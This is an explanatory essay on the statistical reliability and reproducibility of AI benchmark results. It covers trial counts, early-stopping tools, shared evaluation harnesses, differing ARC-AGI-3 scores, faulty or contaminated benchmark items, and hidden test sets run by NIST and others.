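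Some questions need even more trials because they concern repeated success. An evaluator may want to know how often an agent would complete a task 60 times in a row but can run only five attempts. Treating each observed success rate as exact badly inflates the answer. Five successes out of five make success look certain, but if the true rate is 90%, the chance of 60 successes in a row is about 0.2%.

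Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead estimate how success rates are distributed across all the tasks and calculate the long-run figures from that distribution. They averaged the errors for two measures over 60 attempts: the chance that every attempt succeeds, and a summary of the chance that at least one does. With five trials per task, their method reduced the average error from 12.9 points to 4.8 on one collection of 30-task mathematics tests, and from 13.7 points to 1.4 on a set of 3,600 science questions. For one of the 30-task tests, however, the confidence intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct counting once there are as many trials as the question requires.

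### Stopping a test early

An evaluator who plans a fixed number of trials has to guess the variances in advance, and a cautious guess wastes money on results that are already precise. Checking the results during the run and stopping when they are clear invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, because each check increases the probability that random variation produces a "significant" gap. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

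*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a solution from clinical trials called group sequential testing. The evaluator decides beforehand how many times to check the results and applies a stricter threshold at each check, so that the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%. With five checks, the gap has to be more than about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.96. The gap of 2.5 standard errors between A and B would only just exceed that threshold.

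The evaluator can choose a stopping rule to suit the decision. A buyer with a minimum acceptable score can stop testing once the model's score is clearly above or below it. A developer comparing two versions can stop when the difference is clearly too small to matter. Arviv and colleagues applied their method to stored results for 206 vision-language models on 31 benchmarks. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost.

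In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that works with the institute's evaluation software and uses a hierarchical statistical model similar to NIST's. After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability (97% by default). It then applies two stopping rules.

- **Precision.** Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A width of 5 points means that the score is known to within about 2.5 points either way.
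- **Stabilisation.** Testing stops when the interval has almost ceased to shrink. The program fits a line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero.

The program applies the rules to single items and to groups of items, usually one model on one task. It can stop repeating an item once the model's success rate on it is clear, and it can end the test of a whole group early. The statistical model combines information across the group, so the estimate for an item with two trials draws partly on results from the other items.

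The stabilisation rule can end a run while the interval is still wide. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a short guide to the tool, says that a test with a noisy estimate will run to the end of its budget. Pilditch, however, presents stabilisation as a fallback for when reaching the chosen width would take too many trials to be practical. Evaluators therefore need to report the final width and the rule that ended the test. The program records the decision and the reason for it.

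Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds. If a model can carry out an attack on 1% of attempts, 50 trials will contain no success about 60% of the time. An interval based on 50 failures may look narrow, even though the trials missed the rare success that a risk assessor most needs to see. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold, so with the default settings the interval must be narrower than 1 point instead of 5. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

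Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level. Three used pass-or-fail scoring, with GPT-3.5 Turbo answering hard mathematics problems and GPT-4o answering GPQA-Diamond and MMLU questions. The other six used a writing benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored either in 11 grades or on a continuous scale. Pilditch varied performance on the writing tasks by limiting the length of the replies. Each test had about 200 items, ten trials per item and a target width of 5 points for the 97% intervals. All the planned trials ran, and the program recorded where it would have stopped, so the early-stopping score and the full-run score came from the same set of answers.

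The program would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, with an average of 81%. On a scale of 0 to 100, the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The reduction was largest with continuous scoring, because a graded mark carries more information than a pass or a failure. It was smallest for mid-range scores, where results vary most.

These savings are measured against a generous plan of ten trials per item. In the pass-or-fail tests, optstop cut the number of trials by 59% to 84%, to roughly 320 to 820. An evaluator who had planned one trial for each of the 200 items would have saved nothing. A calculation like Miller's could also have achieved much of the reduction. With a within-item variance of 0.08, three trials per item would reach the target width, 70% fewer than planned. But the evaluator would need to know the variance beforehand,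 which optstop does not require.

The tests also left out some important uses. None involved agents, whose trials are the most expensive. The lowest score was about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes never activated, and Pilditch had to check it in a separate analysis. With continuous scoring, the program stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before it had tried every item. This may be fine for an average over similar writing tasks, but with a set of dangerous tasks, the program might stop before trying the one the model could solve.

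The pass-or-fail formula in optstop averages over the items in the test, so its target is closer to benchmark accuracy than to generalised accuracy, although Pilditch calls it a population mean. A five-point interval from optstop therefore does not show that generalised accuracy is known to the same precision. In A and B's example, an interval that narrow for generalised accuracy would require about 1,000 items, even with unlimited trials.

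Evaluators can try the tool without risking any data. AISI suggests running it first on a finished test, then alongside a full test, as Pilditch did, and only then letting it stop trials. The items need to be in random order, because a test that begins with the easiest questions would stop with too high a score.

### Choosing informative items

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to give each model only the most informative items. If a model solves an item 98% of the time, another success adds little information. In the equation above, the information a trial gives about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so one item that the model solves half the time gives as much information as about 13 items that it solves 98% of the time. An adaptive test starts with items of medium difficulty and moves to harder or easier ones depending on the results, as some school examinations do. Pilditch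 cites a study that reduced the number of items by up to 90%.

The evaluator has to know the items' difficulties, usually from running many earlier models on the full benchmark. A new set of hacking tasks has no such earlier results. Even for an old benchmark, the known difficulties may not apply to a new model that is stronger than its predecessors, which is often the model an evaluator most wants to test. Tironi and colleagues cite research in which methods of this kind rarely beat the average of a random sample when applied to stronger models. They also cite a more recent method that can beat it, so the problem may be solvable.

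Unlike choosing informative items, optstop does not require known item difficulties. It can use every item, though it may stop before reaching some of them. It suits new or safety-critical tests. Choosing informative items suits an established benchmark with many items and many similar models, where a full run would add little to what the evaluator already knows.

When grading costs more than running the model, the evaluator can save on grading instead. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, extend prediction-powered inference by sending the expensive grader more of the answers that the cheap one is likely to misgrade. They weight the corrections so that this selection does not bias the average. If the cheap grader errs too often, their method sends every answer to the expensive one.

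### Biased protocols

None of these methods corrects a biased protocol. Suppose B's host cuts the same 14 answers short on every trial. With five trials per item, B would report 64%, plus or minus about 1.8 points. With 500 trials, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, making the wrong score look more convincing. The shortened answers might also make optstop stop sooner, because an item that fails every time has no within-item variance.

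Choosing informative items doesn't correct for errors in the answer key either. If the key is wrong for one item, good models will fail it and it will appear very hard, so an adaptive test may select it for the strongest models.

Repeated trials of one set-up also don't show how results would differ under another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliable their rankings would be under other conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone, which should hold across scaffolds, scored 0.15 to 0.84. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most 0.1, because most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

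An evaluator who wants to know how much a choice matters has to vary it. A could use its five trials per item to try five reasonable prompts once each instead of one prompt five times. This would take the same number of runs, and the spread of the five scores would roughly show how far A's 71% depends on the wording. Tironi and colleagues show that even a small part of the full grid of prompts and questions can be informative. With 300 graded answers from MMLU, their estimate of how scores vary across prompts was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a similar method. A faulty host would still lower all of A's scores, and A would discover this only by reading the transcripts or comparing results with an evaluator who used a different host.

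## What a standard harness guarantees

Evaluators A and B could remove many accidental differences by running the same harness. The harness loads the items, puts them into a prompt template, calls the model, handles failed calls, scores the replies and keeps a log. If A and B share that code and its settings, A can't drop 20 crashed items while B counts them as wrong.

Evaluators who share a harness still have to choose the benchmark, the company or machine that serves the model, the token budget and how much work to put into elicitation. The harness will produce a score whatever they choose, so sharing it settles only part of the evaluation protocol.

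### Four harnesses

*Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, builds each evaluation from a dataset of items and target answers, a solver that produces the model's answers, and a scorer that marks them. The solver can be a single call to the model or a complete agent, including outside products such as Claude Code. Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and cap its messages, tokens, time or cost. It connects to more than 20 model providers and offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains that collection as *Inspect Evals*, so the benchmark code has its own version number.

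EleutherAI's harness has a configuration for each task that specifies the dataset, the number of solved examples and the generation settings. It suits open models because its multiple-choice scoring needs the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Its users include Hugging Face and researchers who check how much compression damages a model.

Stanford's HELM describes each run in a specification that covers the test items, how to turn them into prompts, and which measures to calculate. Stanford publishes detailed records of its own runs, so other researchers can repeat them and compare individual answers.

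Moonshot comes from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions it alongside Inspect as software with many public benchmarks already installed, so outside evaluators don't have to write their own versions.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The case for a shared harness rests on a short argument.

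1. A score depends on the items, the system under test, the evaluation protocol and chance.
2. Two evaluators who run the same version of a harness with the same configuration use the same items and protocol.
3. If they also test the same system, their scores can differ only by chance.

In the 200-item example, A's and B's scores would then be within about 5.5 points of each other 95% of the time. A seven-point gap would suggest that one of the conditions had failed. But a standard harness doesn't guarantee that the scores are valid, because A and B would share any fault in it.

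In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tested such agreement by rerunning three small, older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing each score with the one Stanford published. The results mostly matched, and in several of the exceptions, a condition for agreement was not met.

Harnesses may differ in the quantity they calculate, as well as in prompts and scoring, the kind of differences behind LLaMA's two MMLU scores. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the model's total prediction error and $N$ is the length of the text. A script popular in compression research counts length in tokens and gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. EleutherAI's harness counts words and gives 8.79 for the same predictions. Someone who compared a compressed model's 8.79 from the harness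 with the original's 5.47 from the script would conclude that compression had done serious damage, even if it had done none.

The version condition has to include the software the harness relies on. In HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark, a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and draws 1,000 with a fixed random seed, which is meant to give the same pairs every time. However, a newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, put the rows in a different order, and the same seed then drew 1,000 pairs that were all different from the earlier ones.

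Evaluators may make some configuration choices without noticing. In the model-graded example in the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial, the model under test also grades the answers unless the evaluator names another model. If an evaluator compares two models this way, each model grades its own answers.

For agents, the scaffold is part of the configuration too. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. With a scaffold called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% and Opus 4.5 scored 42.2%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%. Two evaluators using the same tasks and marking could therefore rank the models in opposite orders if they used different scaffolds.

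A change in the system under test caused the largest disagreement among the HELM comparisons that covered the same questions. On a benchmark of simple logical reasoning, HELM cuts each reply at the first line break. Stanford apparently reached the Pythia model through a hosting company, and the model's replies began with a line break, so HELM discarded all their text and scored them zero. Batzner and colleagues ran Pythia on their own machines and got replies that earned a few marks.

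Even when every condition holds, individual marks will differ if the model chooses words at random. Suppose the model has a probability $p_i$ of earning a mark on item $i$. Two runs agree on that item if both succeed or both fail, so the expected share of agreement over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\right].$$

Runs of A and B's model should differ on about 32 of the 200 items, and so agree on about 84%. On WikiFact, a HELM test of factual knowledge that uses random sampling, the new marks matched the old ones about 92% of the time, which Batzner and colleagues consider consistent with chance. That comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Stanford's files had one reply per question and the new files had five.

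### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case, because one organisation ran one model on the benchmark and published two very different scores on the same day. The benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of two-dimensional games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

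ARC Prize uses "harness" for the whole program around the model, including the scaffold. Its two harnesses manage the model's memory differently. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses two features of OpenAI's API, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort.

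| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

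At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. At low effort, it raised the score by 80 points. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the game's history may explain much of the gain. This can't be confirmed from the table, because it has no results with only one of the two features on.

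OpenAI had campaigned for both features before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

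OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. This is a good reason if the aim is to predict how those products will perform, although OpenAI gains from higher scores and wider use of its API. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standardised approach by saying that provider-specific settings would make comparisons unfair.

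ARC Prize also had a reason to exclude custom scaffolds, since their designers may build knowledge of a particular game into them. In one test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection barely applies to the Provider Adapter, because its features are not specific to any game. Astra also scored its 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize has since decided to report results from both harnesses with clear labels, but it still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

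Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the scores of other models that ran on the Standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Its 99.9% shows what it can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Many readers saw the 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage made this comparison. The comparison credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. Sol would probably have scored well above 7.8% with the Provider Adapter, given its gain on the public games.

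The 99.9% also does not establish a lead over other companies' models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but, according to The Next Web, it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

Other evaluators could not fully repeat either result. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and a configuration file for each model, which lists the reasoning levels and token limits, but it keeps the scored games private to prevent contamination. It also runs each setting only once. With the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at low reasoning effort than at none, and without repeated runs evaluators cannot tell whether the difference was due to chance. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every cost in the table exceeds that cap. An evaluator who followed the written policy would have to stop earlier and might report a lower score.

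### A common format for results

Someone comparing two old scores needs to know which conditions the runs shared. *Every Eval Ever* offers a common file format and a public database for this purpose. By May 2026 the database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. The project includes programs that convert results from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness.

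Each record describes one run of one model. It identifies who ran the test, whether they developed the model, the evaluation software, the model and how the evaluator accessed it. For each result, it can give the settings, the statistical uncertainty and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file contains the individual prompts, replies and marks, and for agents the full sequence of tool calls.

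The second file can also include a fingerprint of each item, a short code calculated from the text of the prompt and its correct answer. In the Entity-Matching case, HELM had numbered both sets of questions the same way. Matching them by number would have compared marks on unrelated questions, but the fingerprints showed that the two sets had no questions in common.

The format helps readers see whether past results are comparable, but it can't make them comparable. The database keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores and labels each with the harness that produced it. It also keeps records that turn out to be wrong and marks them as corrected or withdrawn, so that people can repeat earlier analyses. The maintainers do not choose between two runs that followed valid methods.

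Much of the information needed to compare scores is missing. About 99% of results don't identify the platform that served the model. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature or the maximum number of tokens. Around 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often leave out such details. If two of these scores differ, a reader usually can't tell whether the models, the platforms or the settings caused the difference.

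Some gaps come from the format itself. It requires a record's creation time but not the time of the test, so a record might not show whether an evaluator tested Claude during the faults of August 2025 or after Anthropic had fixed them. When EleutherAI's log has no numerical score for an item, the converter enters a zero and labels the answer incorrect.

Requiring complete records would have kept most old results out of the database. Batzner and colleagues roughly estimate that repeating the tests could cost up to $370,000, which is a good reason to keep the existing results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes Jan Batzner, who hopes reporting practices will shift once the community sets a new standard. New runs can meet a stricter standard with little extra work, because the evaluator already has most of the information.

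### The minimum record of a run

Taken together, these failures suggest what another evaluator needs in order to repeat a run.

| Part of the record | What it should contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Dataset version, a fingerprint of each item, any items left out and why | The evaluators test different questions |
| Software | Versions of the harness, the benchmark code and supporting libraries | An update changes the items or the marking |
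| System under test | Exact model version, host or serving program, safeguards, date and time of the test | The same model name refers to different systems |
| Generation settings | Full prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, stopping rules, trials per item | Replies stop early or vary more |
| Agent set-up | Scaffold, tools, memory handling, budget, permitted submissions, feedback | One agent forgets what the other remembers |
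| Scoring | Answer extraction, grader and its instructions, treatment of errors, refusals and cheating | The same reply earns different marks |
| Raw results | Every reply before any trimming, with its mark, token use and errors | Nobody can trace the cause of a gap |

Institutes that test dangerous abilities can't publish all of this, because their test items may be hazardous. Two institutes that hold the same hacking tasks could still exchange fingerprints to confirm that they ran the same versions. The raw replies are the most valuable part to keep. Developers withdraw old models and hosts change how they serve current ones, and after that nobody can repeat the original run, but an evaluator who has the replies can still rescore them under a different rule.

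## What a reference benchmark guarantees

A shared harness lets evaluators A and B run a test the same way, but they still have to agree on which test to run. A reference benchmark is a test that several evaluators adopt as a common standard, much as laboratories use a calibrated weight to check their scales. A national metrology institute, or a laboratory it has approved, compares the weight with a more accurate standard and certifies its mass, with an uncertainty. If a scale reads 1.002 kilograms for a certified one-kilogram weight, the scale is wrong.

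A reference weight is useful because its mass barely changes between calibrations and its certifier has no stake in the result. A benchmark's items, answer key and scoring rule also have to stay the same, and the items have to remain new to the models. No body comparable to a metrology institute certifies that benchmarks meet these conditions. Benchmark makers usually vouch for their own work, and some have an interest in the scores. For example, OpenAI selected the items in SWE-bench Verified and also develops models that compete on it.

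The comparison with a weight fails in two ways. First, no model has a certified score that could serve as the equivalent of the one-kilogram weight, so evaluators can only rerun a model that somebody else has tested and see whether the results agree. Second, a model that trains on a benchmark's items can then pass them without the ability they were written to test, whereas weighing objects does not change a scale in this way.

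### Faulty items

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were faulty. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked the ones they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any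 other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour, such as fixes for two bugs that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. The faulty problems it found make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so at least 16% are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's selection was also a poor way to find tests that accept bad repairs, because most such tests would be among the 362 problems that o3 solved.

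OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

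*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's two reviews, which give about 23% and 25% after excluding tasks whose only flaw is overly lenient tests.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had even more faults. An audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI then released a second version in June 2026. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which left 338.

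Earlier estimates had been far lower. When Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% and called that conservative. The random sample should have been representative, so the reviewers probably missed most of the errors in it. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the update by the consultancy Digital Applied, credits an AI-assisted audit with finding the rest. A benchmark's published error rate counts only the errors that reviewers found, so it is better read as a minimum.

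### Contamination

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects whose code many AI developers train on. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-item benchmark. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

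OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. Each of the three tested models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced a repair from little more than the task's identification number.

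This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect on scores. Suppose a model would solve a share $p$ of new items, a share $c$ of the benchmark has leaked, and the model solves a share $q$ of the leaked items. If the leaked items are no easier than the rest, its score is

$$S=p+c(q-p).$$

If 40 of A and B's 200 items had leaked, and the model solved 99% of those but 64% of the others, it would score 71%. Probing the model's memory can at best estimate $c$. OpenAI says models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it did not publish the share of tasks that had leaked or a corrected score.

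A clean result from such a probe would not rule out contamination either, because a model may have learned the idea behind a repair without being able to recite the code. The probe also does not show which developer has the worst contamination, because OpenAI chose models that do not reason at length before answering and acknowledges that they probably differ in capability. Knowing a project's release notes is a borderline case of contamination, since a human engineer might know them too.

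The same method found less frequent and less severe contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory. For new benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for to remove a benchmark from their training data. Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them and everyone who copies the items also copies the string.

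### Saturation

A benchmark can stop separating the best models well before they reach 100%. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points higher. That lead would not be statistically significant. By Wang's rule of thumb for the standard error, two models tested once on each of the 500 problems would have to differ by about 3.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

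The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose even faster, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, all the models tested scored below 2%. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, which make up most of the benchmark, and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Part of that rise came from the corrected answer key.

Tier 4, the hardest tier, has too few problems to confirm even a ten-point lead from single runs. Digital Applied describes Fable 5 as clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on this tier, at 88% to 78%. These scores correspond to 36 and 32 of 41 problems, and the rule of thumb gives a margin of more than 11 points for so few. Digital Applied reasonably calls the two models tied on Tiers 1–3, where a secondary leaderboard it cites lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% and Fable 5 at 87.0%.

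Harder questions of the same kind may soon run out. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises a May 2026 argument by Epoch researcher Greg Burnham that new benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only items, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who still outperform the models. Longer tasks make each trial more expensive, and answers that are harder to grade bring back disagreements between graders.

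### Corrections and the time series

When a laboratory finds that its one-kilogram weight was two grams light, it can correct its old measurements by a known amount. But correcting a benchmark's answer key changes different models' scores by different amounts. Suppose the key was wrong for 14 of the 200 items. When the evaluator fixes it, a model that had answered all 14 correctly gains seven points, and a model that could not solve any of them gains nothing. If one evaluator used the corrected version and another used the old one, they could report 71% and 64% for the same replies.

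Epoch AI found that the models' ranking changed little on the corrected FrontierMath, but all their scores rose. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. The percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 48 and 29 out of 40, a gain of 12. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections could explain the whole gain only if the model had already answered all 12 correctly. That is possible, but differences in date and perhaps settings between the two scores may also have contributed.

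Someone who plots scores from before and after a benchmark correction on one line will mistake part of the correction's effect for progress. Rescoring stored replies solves this if the answer key is all that changed, but if the question changed too, the old models have to answer it again.

Changing the protocol also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, computing environments and token limits in its own version of SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly although the tasks were the same. Epoch retested the most important models, gave the benchmark a new version number and now starts its standard graph at the upgrade. This prevents false comparisons but hides the earlier trend. Models tested on both versions can help link the two series, just as models tested on different benchmarks can help evaluators put those benchmarks on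 a common scale.

### NIST's hidden test data

Keeping the test items secret is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that uses secret test data. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a useful task to perform on it. Companies or academics can submit models. NIST tests every model with the same data and scoring, then publishes the results. It treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

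The first three tests use images, and the models reply in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size and the measure of each.

| Domain | What the model has to do | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Recognise the state of a tiny electronic device from a plot of its electrical response | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Help check genetic variants using images of short stretches of the genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
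| Public safety | Recognise events that need an emergency response | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which typically combines missed events and false alarms |

At launch, NIST had results from only one model. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed an "Example Model 1" with an error of 0.27 on the quantum-dot test and a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.30. For each image, the model gives the probabilities of a single dot, a double dot and no dot, and NIST compares them with an expert's label. Readers can't tell from the page's short description whether 0.27 is good, because it's unclear whether NIST adds the squared errors for the three states or averages them. A model that gave each state a probability of one third would have an error of 0.67 if NIST adds them and 0.22 if it averages them, so the example model could be better or worse than this uninformed answer.

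NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests, but for now it will accept very few new tests and models. It tests models in the order they arrive, and in the early phases it selects data providers by how easy their tests should be to add and how much impact it expects. NIST's *FAQs* cautions against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a leaderboard may lack the models that a government most wants to compare.

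### Secrecy and outside checking

FedScoop describes another hidden benchmark, DualChem, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale AI, a company that builds datasets and tests, produced it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that the data had to be held out for people to trust the results.

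Secrecy prevents models from being trained on a test, but it also makes faults harder for outsiders to find. The LessWrong audit was possible because anyone can read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems, too few to reveal the overall error rate, and a benchmark's maker can choose its best items for publication. NIST's neutrality between models doesn't guarantee that AITE's labels are correct. If a data provider mislabels images, every model's score may suffer, and developers will have no way to see why.

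Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee its quality either. The faults in SWE-bench Verified were open to inspection for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. People also need a reason to look for faults, and checking is expensive when it takes six engineers per problem.

A benchmark may also be secret from the public but available to a company whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Digital Applied says that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. Scores on those 20 problems are therefore better evidence for comparing OpenAI's models with other companies'.

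Even without such an agreement, an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API sends the items to the developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to benchmark proprietary models. In such a double-blind test, the developer should not see the items and the evaluator should not see the model's weights. This would solve the access problem, but it would not correct errors in the answer key.

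For most capability tests, it is probably best to keep the scored items secret but let outside experts do part of the certifier's job by inspecting a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The one-in-20 estimate for FrontierMath shows that these experts would also need enough time and good tools, including strong models to help find errors in the answer key. When several of these models independently give the same "wrong" answer, the key is worth rechecking.

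Some tests can avoid the conflict between secrecy and checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and anyone can inspect them. However, once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it. Few subjects outside mathematics have answers that a computer can check so completely.

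### When evaluators agree on an invalid score

Before the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, ran the benchmark with its own installation of the testing software. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS validated this set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An independent evaluator had thus confirmed a developer's figures, as reproducibility requires.

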